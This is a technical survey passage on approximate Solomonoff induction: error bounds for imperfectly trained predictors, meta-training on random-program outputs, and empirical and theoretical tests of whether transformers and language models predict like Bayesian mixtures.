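In May 2026, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* called for guarantees that cover imperfect training. That October, Li and Teng (2026) supplied some in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. They consider any predictor whose expected log loss on the training mixture is at most η bits above the minimum, where η is the total excess over a whole sequence, however long, not the excess per symbol.

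They measure error as Solomonoff's convergence theorem does, so the exact mixture's total error on a source with prior weight w is at most log₂(1/w) × ln 2. For the imperfect predictor, Li and Teng prove that

total error ≤ 1.1 × [log₂(1/w) + η/w].

The term η/w appears because only a fraction w of the training sequences come from the source. If the predictor loses L extra bits on each of those sequences and none on the others, its expected loss rises by wL. L can therefore reach η/w before the expected extra loss exceeds η.

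Suppose η is 0.01 bits and the source has a complexity of 20 bits, so its weight w is about 2^(−20) and it produces about one training sequence in a million. The exact mixture's total error is at most about 14. For the imperfect predictor, η/w is about 10,500, even though an excess of 0.01 bits is very small. The best networks achieved about that excess over 256 symbols in the experiments with changing coins.

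### The rare-prefix construction

Could a nearly perfect predictor really do so badly? Li and Teng show how to build one:

1. Take a source that always prints the same binary sequence z. Choose a beginning of z, called y, that has a low probability q under the mixture.
2. Copy the mixture's predictions everywhere except after y.
3. After y, predict 1/2 for each of the next N symbols, as long as the data continue to follow z.

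On training data, the changed predictions are used with probability at most q. When used, each adds at most 1 bit of expected loss, so the total expected excess is at most qN bits. The builder can therefore set N to η/q, rounded down. But when the source is z, the data always begin with y, so all N changed predictions are used. Each has a squared error of 1/2, because it is off by 1/2 on each of the two symbols.

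If q is 2^(−20), N is 10,485. The predictor loses N bits on a stretch of z, while the exact mixture loses at most about 20 bits on the whole sequence. Its total squared error is at least 5,242, while the mixture's is at most 14.

The probability q is at least the source's own weight w, and the construction works best when q is close to w, which means that hardly any other source prints y. Li and Teng find infinitely many such sources. Each prints m ones, a zero, m bits with no pattern, and then zeros forever. Any program that prints the patternless bits has to contain them, so only sources about as complex as this one give y much probability. For these sources, the worst nearly perfect predictor has an error of at least a constant times K + η2^K. The upper bound therefore has the right form, but the constant depends on the reference machine, so the 20-bit example shows only the order of magnitude.

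An error this large also takes more than 10,000 symbols to build up. The error is smaller on shorter sequences, but in practice η usually grows with length. A network that loses 0.001 bits per symbol more than the mixture could still make coin-flip predictions throughout sequences from binary sources that together make up 0.1% of the training data.

### Average scores and rare tasks

The same flaw has little effect on average. Li and Teng prove that if test sources occur as often as they did in training, imperfect training adds at most η ln 2 (0.007 in the example) to the average total error. The 10,485 extra bits affect only about one sequence in a million, so they add 0.01 bits to the average loss.

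The proof uses the fact that the mixture's probability at each step is the mean of the sources' probabilities, weighted by how likely each source is given the past. The mean squared distance from a set of numbers to any other number is their variance plus the squared distance from their mean to that number. Replacing the mixture with the network therefore increases the mean squared distance from the sources' probabilities by exactly the average squared gap between the network's probability and the mixture's.

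A good average score is thus weak evidence of good performance on any particular rare task. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models can do well on benchmarks and badly in rare situations. But they offer no experiments, and their construction proves only that such a predictor exists, not that gradient descent would produce it. The transformers in the regression experiments also departed from their training mixture, which helped them on new tasks.

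Many practical cases fall between a single source and the full training mix. Suppose no source is more than C times as common in the test as in training. Li and Teng prove that the average total error then exceeds that of the ideal mixture for the test by at most

ln 2 × (√(log₂ C) + √(Cη))²,

which is of order log C + Cη. The table compares an exact mixture with a predictor that misses the minimum by 0.01 bits.

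| C | Limit for the exact training mixture | Limit for η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same mix as in training) | 0 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 8.9 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 129 |
| 2²⁰ (a test on one source of weight 2^(−20)) | 13.9 | 7,900 |

The limit grows only with the logarithm of C for the exact mixture, but with even a tiny training error it grows almost in proportion to C once the shift is large.

This gives developers a reason to add data for rare but important tasks. If a developer raises a task family's share from one training sequence in a million to one in a hundred, the limit for that family falls from thousands to 8.9, while the limit for the original mix rises only from 0.007 to about 0.03. Both new limits assume that training still comes within 0.01 bits of the new mixture. Li and Teng apply the same reasoning to fine-tuning, where developers often mix in original training data so that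 the model does not lose earlier skills.

Another remedy is to change what training minimizes. If the training sequences have category labels, a developer can minimize the excess loss of the worst category instead of the average. Training on the square of each sequence's total log loss also helps, because it penalizes large losses more heavily. This replaces the term η/w in the limit with its square root, with η measured in the new loss, but also adds a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length. The best predictor under this loss is no longer the Bayesian mixture.

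None of this determines how much data it takes to make η small. Some of the excess comes from the network's limits and imperfect optimization. Li and Teng prove that the chance of a large excess beyond that falls exponentially with the number of training sequences. But the exponent in their proof contains the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. If every 100-bit sequence is possible, that probability is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the bound is useless until there are more than 2²⁰⁰ training sequences. The expected excess can be infinite, because a network may assign zero probability to something that didn't occur in training.

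Imperfect training also makes the choice of reference machine more important. If each source's complexity differs by at most c bits between two machines, switching machines can change a source's share by a factor of up to 4^c. The exact mixture's limit rises only in proportion to c, but a nearly perfect predictor's limit includes a term of order 4^c η. A difference of 10 bits allows a factor of about a million, as in the last row of the table. For an interpreter of 100,000 bits, no achievable η would give a useful guarantee.

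## What do networks learn from the output of random programs?

Networks trained on the output of random programs learn general skills, such as copying and continuing a pattern, which help them predict text, images and sound that they never saw in training. Nobody knows how close they come to Solomonoff induction, because nobody can calculate its ideal predictions to compare them with. The choice of programs matters a lot, since most random programs print nothing worth learning.

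### A universal prior with limits

By the meta-training theorem, a network trained perfectly on samples from the universal prior M would predict as Solomonoff induction does. In principle, coin tosses fed to the reference machine supply such samples. But a program can be arbitrarily long, run forever or never stop printing, so Grau-Moya and colleagues set a limit on each:

M_{s,L,n}(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

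where the sum runs over the programs of at most L bits whose output begins with x within s steps, and any string of more than n symbols has probability zero. As the limits rise, this prior approaches M from below.

Calculating the prior exactly could require running about 2^L programs, so the network has to learn the probabilities from samples instead. Drawing each sample requires running only one random program for at most s steps.

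Many programs stop printing before they reach n symbols. Grau-Moya and colleagues pad these outputs with arbitrary symbols and leave the padding out of the loss. The best possible network then matches the rescaled prior.

### Changing the distribution of programs

Most random programs print very little or something trivial. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* reports that choosing each instruction with a simple statistical model conditioned on the previous two instructions made "interesting" programs 137 times as common.

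Let Q(p) be the probability that a program chosen in the new way begins with p. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the mixture stays universal with Q(p) in place of 2^(−length of p), provided that Q is computable, that it gives every finite beginning a positive probability, and that this probability shrinks to zero as the beginning gets longer. The proof uses arithmetic coding in reverse. A decoder that uses Q can turn fair coin flips into programs with distribution Q. Putting this decoder in front of the reference machine makes another universal machine, which runs on ordinary coin flips. Changing the distribution of programs is therefore equivalent to changing the reference machine.

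Q must also be a proper probability distribution, with nothing lost from one step to the next. If every program of ℓ bits had a weight of 4^(−ℓ), the mixture would fail even on fair coin flips. Its probability for the flip that came next would keep falling below 1/3, however many flips it had seen. (The speed prior S_Fast counts program length twice in the same way.)

The theorem covers only the prior without limits. Under the limits of a real experiment, the mixture leaves out nearly all computable sources, whatever Q is, and Q determines which of the remaining sources are common enough for a network to learn.

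### Five architectures on three kinds of data

Grau-Moya and colleagues used a variant of Brainf*ck, a minimal programming language. Its seven instructions move a pointer along a tape of 200 cells, add 1 to the current cell or subtract 1 from it, mark the two ends of a loop with brackets, and print the current cell. The machine ignores unmatched brackets, so every string of instructions is a valid program. It stops after 1,000 steps or 256 printed symbols.

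They trained transformers and four types of recurrent network, each in three sizes, on 64 million sequences per run. The recurrent types were plain networks, LSTMs (which retain information better over long stretches), networks with an added stack for memory, and networks with an added tape.

In one set of runs, the data came from random context trees instead of programs. Context tree weighting is the exact Bayesian predictor for such data, and the largest transformers and LSTMs matched it almost perfectly. This is good evidence that networks can learn a large Bayesian mixture, but a fast algorithm can already compute that mixture.

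On the output of random programs, larger networks again did better, and outputs of longer programs were harder to predict. There was no exact answer to compare with, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used what they called a "Solomonoff upper bound". They took the program that had printed each output, removed redundant instructions, and converted the probability of the shortened program into bits. All the networks had a lower loss than this bound, even though they never saw the programs.

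A network can beat the bound and still be far from M, because M adds up the weights of all the programs that print an output, while the bound counts only one. If a thousand equally probable programs print the same output, M's loss is about 10 bits below the bound. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe the bound as "rather loose".

They also tested whether the training transferred to other data. Transformers trained on random programs did slightly better than chance on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string. LSTMs transferred best to the context-tree data.

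When networks trained on context-tree sequences of 256 symbols were tested on sequences of 1,024, the LSTMs did somewhat worse and the transformers failed badly, while context tree weighting was unaffected. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* suggests that the transformers failed because they had not been trained on the codes that mark positions beyond 256.

Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge they can't guarantee that their networks share the universality of Solomonoff induction. A low average loss would not prove that they do, since Li and Teng showed that a nearly perfect predictor can still fail on rare sources. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, extends Li and Teng's result to agents that act on such predictions, and notes that work of this kind has not certified the required closeness for any deployed predictor.

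Training on random programs may not be necessary for predicting their output. In an informal one-week project, a researcher gave 10,000 binary samples from the same kind of generator to GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019, without further training. A transformer trained on such samples predicted them best, but only by a small margin, and every GPT-2 model easily beat simple statistical models that use only the last few symbols. Larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better than smaller ones. The specially trained transformer had only about a tenth of the training that Grau-Moya and colleagues used, and most of the samples were short, so the narrow margin is weak evidence that language models approximate Solomonoff induction.

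### Random networks in place of random programs

In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) generated training data using LSTMs with random weights. Each LSTM took in sequences, which were at first constant or noise, and produced new sequences of 512 characters. These outputs became inputs for later random LSTMs, so a sequence could pass through several rounds of computation.

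Bloem proves that this process can imitate a universal machine. A random LSTM has some positive probability p of computing exactly one step of the machine, so n consecutive rounds can compute n steps with probability pⁿ. But this adds n log₂(1/p) bits to the regret bound. Even if p were one in a million (it is almost certainly far smaller), 1,000 steps would add about 20,000 bits. A sequence of 512 characters takes only 4,096 bits uncompressed, so the guarantee is useless at the length used in training. Bloem concedes that calling the practical method "universal" is a slight overstatement.

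Bloem trained a transformer on about 20 million of these sequences, then tested it on Wikipedia, a German book and two collections of program code without training it on any of them. It nevertheless predicted all four substantially better than a statistical model with the same 512 characters of context and settings tuned for each dataset. Larger transformers also predicted the real data better than smaller ones.

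The transformer did worse on most of the artificial tests, which have simple rules. In one test, six random bits are followed by the same six in reverse order. A predictor that knew the rule would have a loss of 0.5 bits per character, but the transformer did not solve the task. A predictor close to Solomonoff induction should find such a short rule quickly.

When Bloem trained the network further on real data, it reached about the same final loss as a network that started from random weights, but with about a million fewer sequences. The earlier training had used 20 million artificial sequences, so the method reduces the total amount of training only if many later tasks share the same starting network.

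### A generator that learns what to propose

Bloem and Grau-Moya et al. fixed the source of random computations in advance. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained a second network, the generator, to choose the programs for the learner. Both networks are transformers that start from random weights. In each round, the generator writes programs in an extended version of Brainf*ck that can also read random bytes, and the learner trains to predict their output. The generator then receives a reward for each program and learns to write more programs like those that scored well.

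An obvious reward would be the learner's loss, but the generator could then score highly by printing random bytes. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward a program if learning from its output would change the learner's weights along the same lines as its recent progress. If g is the gradient of the learner's loss on the output, the reward is

| g · (θ_half − θ_now) |,

where θ_now is the learner's current weights and θ_half is its weights halfway through the training so far. (The full formula also scales each weight by the optimizer's step size.)

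Suppose the learner has two weights, and since the halfway point the first has moved by 3 and the second has not moved. An output with gradient (0.2, 0) gets a reward of 0.6. A sequence that the learner has already mastered might have gradient (0.001, 0) and get 0.003. Random bytes might produce a large gradient in an unrelated direction, such as (0, 0.5), and get 0. Because the reward is an absolute value, the generator is also rewarded for outputs on which the learner has recently got worse.

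Each round also replays older programs and makes small changes to successful ones. A penalty limits how far the generator moves from the uniform distribution over programs. Like Solomonoff's prior, this distribution favours short programs.

The generator found structured programs much sooner than random sampling would. By round 512, with about a thousand new programs per round, it had written programs that print Fibonacci-like, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. Cowsik and colleagues found no programs of these kinds among 164 million uniformly random ones, although 1,526 printed arithmetic sequences.

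The learner could also work out rules from examples with its weights fixed. Given enough examples, it almost always correctly reversed strings, followed the operations of a stack and recalled paired items. When adding two bytes, it got the four low-order bits right after about four examples and the four high-order bits after about eight. Learners trained on uniformly random programs showed little of this ability.

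### Loss on text, images and sound

Cowsik and colleagues tested their learners on web text, images, speech, melodies, DNA, program code and formal mathematics. The learners' weights never changed in response to any of these data. As computation C increased, the loss in bits per byte followed a power law:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−b),

where E is the level at which the fitted curve flattens out and b determines how quickly the loss approaches it. Learners trained on a fixed universal prior improved much more slowly, although both methods could draw on exactly the same programs.

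For text, b was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removes about 25% of the remaining gap to E. Published exponents for networks trained on text itself range from 0.048 to 0.099, or reductions of 10% to 20%. Self-play also had a higher exponent than direct training on images and audio, but a lower one on C code and formal mathematics.

A high exponent does not guarantee a low loss, because E differs between the two kinds of training. Cowsik and colleagues divide what a network learns into structure that many sources share and facts about one particular source. Self-play can teach more of the shared structure, but no amount of it can teach the vocabulary of English. The network has to pick that up from the few thousand bytes it can read at once, and the facts it is missing raise E.

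The absolute losses show how much is missing. The table gives these losses in bits per byte for networks with one million parameters, averaged in groups of four. The middle column is for runs in which the experimenters randomly shuffled the rewards among the programs.

| Test data | Self-play | Shuffled rewards | Uniformly random programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 5.96 | 7.75 |
| C code | 4.16 | 4.79 | 7.92 |
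| Images | 5.96 | 7.14 | 7.83 |
| 8-bit audio | 2.27 | 2.91 | 3.93 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 3.26 | 7.09 |
| DNA | 2.29 | 2.50 | 3.02 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 | 8.02 |

A predictor that gives all 256 byte values equal probability has a loss of 8 bits per byte, so at 5.34 bits the self-play network would compress web text to about 67% of its size. In tests by Delétang and colleagues, gzip compressed Wikipedia to 48% of its size, even when it restarted every 2,048 bytes. Larger self-play networks do better, but the largest so far have fewer than 25 million parameters.

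A predictor can also reach some of the low figures with less understanding of the data than one might assume. The DNA file uses eight symbols, the four bases in upper and lower case, and the case usually stays the same for long stretches. A predictor that used only this pattern and guessed among the four bases would have a loss of slightly more than 2 bits per symbol, which is better than 2.29.

The middle column shows results with shuffled rewards, which give the generator no information about which programs were useful. The loss on text still falls by about three-quarters as much as with real rewards, while the loss on images falls by little more than a third as much. Some of the advantage over random programs must therefore come from other parts of the method. One possible source is the step that alters old programs. It draws them evenly from different lengths and depths of nested loops,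 which could make complex programs more common.

In training, Cowsik and colleagues used natural data only to choose settings such as the learning rate. They chose these by the average loss on web text and DNA, because loss on self-generated data is a poor guide. They describe this as limited leakage. It makes the results for text and DNA less independent than those for images and sound, but it doesn't explain the advantage over the fixed prior, since they tuned the fixed-prior method on the same data.

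As in Bloem's experiment, the main practical benefit was faster convergence. When Cowsik and colleagues then trained a self-play network on images, it converged after 421 million tokens instead of 588 million. For audio, it converged after 320 million instead of 496 million. By the end of training, most of the difference in loss had disappeared. These figures don't include the compute used for self-play.

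### How much comes from the architecture?

The meta-training theorem doesn't cover sequences outside the training mixture, and when data is limited, rare sequences inside the mixture may have little effect on the network. A network's predictions for an English sentence then depend partly on how its architecture generalizes from other sequences. So successful transfer might reflect the design of transformers as much as anything universal in the training data.

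Several results support this objection. After training on the output of the same random programs, transformers transferred best to algorithmic tasks and LSTMs to context trees. The two types also matched the exact Bayesian predictor at the training length but behaved very differently on longer sequences.

The generator also has biases. Bloem got better results with training data from random LSTMs than with data from the machine of Grau-Moya and colleagues. One possible reason is that LSTMs naturally produce sequences more like text. Another is that they run efficiently on graphics processors, so they did more computation in the same time.

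But architecture can't be the whole explanation. Cowsik and colleagues used the same type of transformer throughout, and changing only the method of choosing programs reduced its loss on text from 7.75 to 5.34 bits per byte. They also trained transformers on strings from random grammars, which have nested structure like language. These transformers did better on text and code than those trained on self-play programs, but worse on images, music and speech. The training data therefore affect both how much transfers and to which kinds of data. Cowsik and colleagues did not train other architectures on the self-play programs, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on using a transformer.

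## Do language models predict like Bayesians in practice?

Small transformers trained on artificial data predict almost exactly as a Bayesian mixture would, even on some kinds of data that are rare in training. Large language models come close on simple data, but their predictions drift and depend on the order of the examples. In principle, a transformer that can write out intermediate steps, and has enough room for them, can run any program, but training may not find one that approximates universal prediction.

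### Networks trained on a known mixture

In 2022 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues explained in-context learning by treating training text as a mixture of topics. They argued that a language model infers the hidden topic from its prompt. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, note that the guarantees behind this explanation are asymptotic and cover only artificial data generated by hidden Markov models. These models move at random between unseen states and output symbols that depend on the current state.

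In the same year, Samuel Müller and colleagues built predictors for priors they chose by meta-training on artificial datasets. TabPFN, a later prior-fitted network for tables, trains on millions of synthetic tables. It then reads the labelled rows of a real table as context and predicts the remaining labels without changing its weights. Its accuracy depends on how closely the real table resembles the synthetic ones.

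Several groups have since checked transformers against exact or nearly exact answers. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes experiments by Reuter and colleagues, who trained transformers to infer the unknown quantities in standard statistical models. The transformers' results often matched those of slow sampling methods, which are the standard benchmark. *Universal priors* (2026) compared a transformer with the exact Bayesian estimator for priors simple enough to calculate, and their estimates were very close. On inputs longer than those in training, the transformer behaved more like a modified Bayesian estimator that raises the likelihood of the data to some power.

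Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, designed tasks that a network could not solve by memorizing. In one, a secret code pairs 20 inputs with 20 outputs, and every sequence uses a new code. After 16 pairs, four outputs remain unpaired, and the Bayesian prediction gives each a probability of 1/4. There are 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, and the transformer was trained on 100,000 of them. Its predictions for new inputs differed from the exact Bayesian predictions by a KL divergence of about 0.001 bits.

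Feder and Urbanke used the exact Bayesian predictor to forecast how transformers would behave on altered data. In their main source, each of 64 symbols stands for a pair of values from 1 to 8. The first value depends only on the previous first value, and the second only on the previous second. They trained transformers on many such sources, then shuffled the symbols in the test sequences, which made the two values depend on each other. A Bayesian predictor that still assumes independence cannot learn this dependence, however many symbols it sees. After 1,024 symbols, its loss was 2.299 bits per symbol higher than that of a predictor that knew the source, and the transformer's was 2.309 bits higher.

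Shuffled sequences are extremely rare in training, so a low average loss would not guarantee this agreement. The transformer made nearly the same mistake as the Bayesian predictor, which is stronger evidence than a match on familiar data. When the rules for both values changed mid-sequence, the extra loss should have been 0.345 bits, twice that for one change, and it was 0.350 bits. Any predictor that treats the two values separately and in the same way would show this doubling, so the doubling is weaker evidence for Bayesian prediction in particular.

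Another test examined predictions made just after a symbol's first appearance, when there was no direct evidence of what follows it. In one family of sources, all symbols tend to have the same successors, so a Bayesian predictor can learn from what followed other symbols. Transformers trained on this family came within 0.015 bits of the Bayesian predictor. Transformers trained on a family without this shared tendency correctly gave all 64 symbols almost equal probability.

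These experiments used at most 64 symbols and 26 million parameters. Feder and Urbanke also point out that a matching loss does not prove that the network calculates a posterior.

### Beliefs inside the network

Some researchers have looked for posterior probabilities in the activations. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Adam Shai and colleagues that transformers represent these probabilities linearly, so the probabilities of a source's hidden states can be computed as weighted sums of the activations. This shows that the network contains the information. To test whether the network uses it to predict, an experiment would have to change the activations and check that the predictions change accordingly.

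Attention resembles Bayesian averaging. It gives each earlier position a weight and outputs the weighted average of the vectors at those positions. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, gives assumptions under which each weight is the posterior probability that a position holds the relevant information, so the output is a posterior mean.

But a posterior mean can discard information that the prediction needs. If a value is equally likely to be 1 or −1, its mean is 0, the same as if it were certain to be 0. Chedid splits a transformer's excess log loss into two parts: the loss from information missing in its internal representation, and the loss from the last stage, which turns that representation into probabilities. Even perfect posterior means do not guarantee that either part is small.

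### The martingale test

For a large language model, nobody can calculate the exact mixture, so researchers test properties that Bayesian predictions must have. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used data whose order carries no information, such as tosses of one coin. A Bayesian predictor that knows the order is irrelevant must satisfy

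P(next item is z | data) = P(item k steps ahead is z | data)

for every k. This is the martingale property.

Suppose Laplace's rule of succession has seen 7 heads in 10 tosses. It gives heads a probability of 8/12, or 2/3. Now let it invent the next toss using that probability and predict the one after. If the invented toss is heads, the new prediction is 9/13, and if it is tails, 8/13. The average is

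2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 2/3,

the same as before. An invented toss contains no new information, so on average it should not change the prediction. A model that tends to repeat itself might instead predict heads with probability 0.80 after inventing heads and 0.60 after inventing tails. Its average would rise to 0.73, so it would become more confident in heads without seeing any new data.

Falck and colleagues illustrate the practical danger with a drug trial. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to predict the rest before deciding whether to stop the trial early. If the model violates the property, its forecast can depend on which patient's result it predicts first, even though the order of the patients is arbitrary.

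One study had language models generate continuations of three kinds of data and checked whether the statistics fell within the range expected from a reference Bayesian model.

| Data | Items shown | Items generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the range, except for GPT-4 |
| Coin tosses | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Numbers from a bell curve | 100 | 50 | Every model except GPT-3.5 outside the range |
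| Symptoms and diagnoses in words | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both outside the range |

Falck and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3. In a related test, the uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly with more coin tosses than a Bayesian's would. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on coin tosses.

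Long continuations are a harsh test because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has about a 63% chance of making at least one error in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues therefore relied mainly on short continuations and removed outliers.

### What a failed test means

A model that fails the test can't be a Bayesian predictor that treats order as irrelevant, but it could still be another kind of Bayesian predictor. For example, the mixture of "all zeros", "alternating" and "fair coin" from the first section is Bayesian and fails the test. After a single 0, it assigns probability 1/2 to the next symbol being 0 but 5/6 to the symbol after that being 0, because "all zeros" and "alternating" both have a 0 in third place.

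Solomonoff's mixture also includes sources that produce outcomes whose order matters, and so does the text that language models learn from. Fifty coin tosses should rule out most of these sources, so a good Bayesian predictor of web text should come close to passing the test. But it might still expect the list of tosses to end or switch to a different pattern, especially over a long continuation.

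Another reply, from *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, is that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the optimum of training, which real models do not reach. This is correct, but any violation could be explained away like this, so the size of the violation matters.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measure the effect of example order in bits. They prove that a model's excess loss, averaged over different orders of the same examples, equals the excess loss of its averaged prediction plus a penalty for using only one order. Suppose the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.6, and the model gives 0.7 with the examples in one order and 0.5 in another. The averaged prediction is right, and using a single order adds about 0.03 bits of loss per prediction. A large change in probability can therefore have a modest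 effect on log loss.

After 256 coin tosses, the predictions of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, were 0.020 and 0.011 bits per toss worse than the exact Bayesian ones. Chlon and colleagues first mixed in a 1% uniform guess so that no symbol had zero probability. Though small, these extra losses were about four to seven times the roughly 0.003 bits per toss that the Bayesian predictor loses at that stage from not knowing the bias. On a harder task, predicting the next digit in pairs of numbers related by a noisy linear rule, the 7-billion-parameter model was 0.39 bits worse after 25 pairs and 0.13 bits worse after 100.

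After hundreds of tosses, every sensible method gives nearly the same answer, so a close match is also weak evidence for Bayesian prediction in particular. Chlon and colleagues therefore compared the models with a predictor that uses the observed frequencies. The models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones, and the difference was largest when there were few examples.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated the martingale test on multiple-choice questions in *From Drift to Coherence*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same question many times in sequence, with its earlier answers in view. The average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. First showing the model five answers it had given independently removed most of the drift. On a set of common-sense questions, this raised accuracy from 50% to 78%, which matched the accuracy from asking each question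 once.

Stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but do not prove it. The averages may stabilize partly because the model copies its own earlier answers, a kind of feedback that Kim and colleagues suggest. The property also does not guarantee good predictions. A predictor that always gives heads a probability of 1/2 satisfies it but learns nothing from the data.

### Which prior does the network follow?

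A network that behaves like a Bayesian may not use its training data as the prior. Transformers trained on enough different regression rules behave as if they had seen every possible rule. Raventós and colleagues found that this took about 16,000 training rules when each rule had 8 coefficients, 33,000 when it had 16, and 66,000 when it had 32. The volume of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of coefficients, so the transformers can't have succeeded by memorizing enough rules to cover it.

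They also tested whether the transformers were just remembering the training rules imprecisely. They blurred each rule in the exact memorizing predictor by whatever amount gave the best results on new rules, and the transformers still did better.

Wurgaft and colleagues reproduced the shift between memorizing and generalizing in regression, classification and draws from urns. A weighted average of the two Bayesian predictors, with three fitted parameters, matched the transformers' predictions almost perfectly throughout training. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) found that greater task diversity also narrows the gap between old and new tasks for a learner with fixed internal features, but reduces accuracy on the old ones.

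Cagnetta and Christensen derive when the shift should happen for documents that each draw words at random from one of D topics. The general strategy is to count the words in the document and add one to each count, and a learner can acquire it from an amount of data that does not depend on D. The specialised strategy requires learning every topic. With K words in the vocabulary and N training documents of T words each, the excess loss of an ideal learner is about

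D(K − 1) / (2NT) nats per word.

Specialising therefore takes many more training words than there are word probabilities to learn. With 512 topics and a 32-word vocabulary, there are about 16,000 probabilities, so 1.6 million training words bring the excess down to about 0.005 nats. Small transformers followed the predicted curve, which had no fitted parameters. In a related experiment with a 64-word vocabulary, transformers trained on 32 topics did worse than uniform guessing on new topics, while those trained on 8,192 predicted new and old topics about equally well.

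This theory implies that a good enough learner always specializes eventually, which doesn't easily fit the regression results. Raventós and colleagues trained on about 2 billion examples. With 33,000 rules of 8 coefficients each, that is nearly 8,000 examples per coefficient, yet more training made the transformers generalize better. Lack of capacity doesn't obviously explain this either, since widening the smaller network raised the threshold but widening the larger one had no effect. Penalizing large weights lowered the threshold, and they suspect that training itself has a similar implicit effect.

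Whether language models predict like Bayesians is harder to settle, because nobody can list the "tasks" in web text. Feder and Urbanke add that if the training data are not fresh draws from a stable family of sources, there is no exact Bayesian predictor for the network to approximate.

### What a transformer can compute

A transformer makes each prediction by passing its context through a fixed number of layers. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that, at realistic numerical precision, one pass can solve only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, one pass can't simulate even some simple finite-state machines on arbitrarily long inputs.

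Limited depth restricts a transformer less on inputs of moderate length. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (Young and Witbrock, 2024) cites work by Liu and colleagues on shortcuts that let a transformer simulate a finite-state machine with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps. A thousand steps might then need only a few dozen layers. But no such shortcut is known for programs in general.

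Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit on depth, because each symbol the transformer writes becomes input to the next pass. A network with 100 layers that writes 1,000 symbols can run up to 100,000 layers in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of written steps can grow polynomially with the length of the input, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

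Earlier proofs that transformers can run any program often relied on unlimited precision. Young and Witbrock explain that the digits of a single neuron's value can then serve as a memory of any size, but real networks store only a few digits. In 2025 Qian Li and Yuyi Wang proved that a transformer with a fixed number of weights, each stored in a fixed number of bits, can simulate any Turing machine if its context window is long enough. Their construction uses the window as a queue, in which the transformer reads the oldest symbol and writes a new one at the end, and the oldest then drops out. The window must be about as long as the memory the program needs.

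A transformer with a fixed window has only finitely many states, like any physical computer. A window of a million symbols from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds about 17 million bits, enough for many useful programs. However, a model may not use all of a long window. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) argues that as the context grows without limit, a transformer's predictions come to depend only on the latest symbol. The proof assumes that the statistics of the text never change, which is rarely true of real prompts.

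No transformer can represent M, because M is uncomputable. A transformer that writes out intermediate steps could run a computable approximation such as Levin search, but this would be far too slow. The log loss in ordinary language-model training also measures single-pass predictions. To benefit from intermediate steps, the model would have to stop and calculate before predicting each symbol.

### What training can find

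In proofs of Turing completeness, mathematicians choose the weights by hand, and gradient descent may never find them. According to Young and Witbrock, Delétang and colleagues found in experiments that networks generalized worse on tasks that require more powerful kinds of machine. One proposed explanation is that gradient descent leaves small errors in the weights, which build up over a long computation.

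Young and Witbrock also argue that large random networks probably already contain something close to any given program, and that training strengthens the useful ones, though their argument is much weaker than a proof. They suggest that averaging the weights of networks that run different programs might produce a mixture of those programs, but acknowledge that the programs would all store their working memory in the same neurons. Alternatively, they propose that transformers may be closer to mixtures of finite-state machines than to mixtures of all programs.

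An experiment by Agarwal and colleagues suggests that a network can have enough memory for a task and still fail to learn it. Each network read 16 pairs of symbols and then had to recall the partner of a given symbol. A transformer reached 100% accuracy, and Mamba, a newer type of recurrent network, reached 97.8%. An LSTM reached 0.5%, which is about chance. They attribute the failure to the LSTM's architecture. But each pair contains 16 bits of information, so a layer with 128 memory cells could hold all 256 bits at 2 bits per cell. Training may instead have failed to find a way to store and retrieve the pairs.

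More layers and more training can bring a transformer's loss close to that of an exact Bayesian predictor. In one of Feder and Urbanke's sources, each of 16 symbols stands for a pair of values, and the code changes with every sequence, so the predictor has to discover it from the data. After 1,024 symbols, transformers with two layers lost about 0.14 bits per symbol more than a predictor that knew the source, slightly worse than the 0.124 bits for a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs. Transformers with eight layers, trained on four times as many sequences, lost 0.040 bits, compared with 0.038 for the exact Bayesian predictor. Because depth and training increased together, the experiment doesn't show whether the smaller networks were unable to represent the solution or had not trained long enough to find it.

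## Do neural networks favour simple functions before they see any data?

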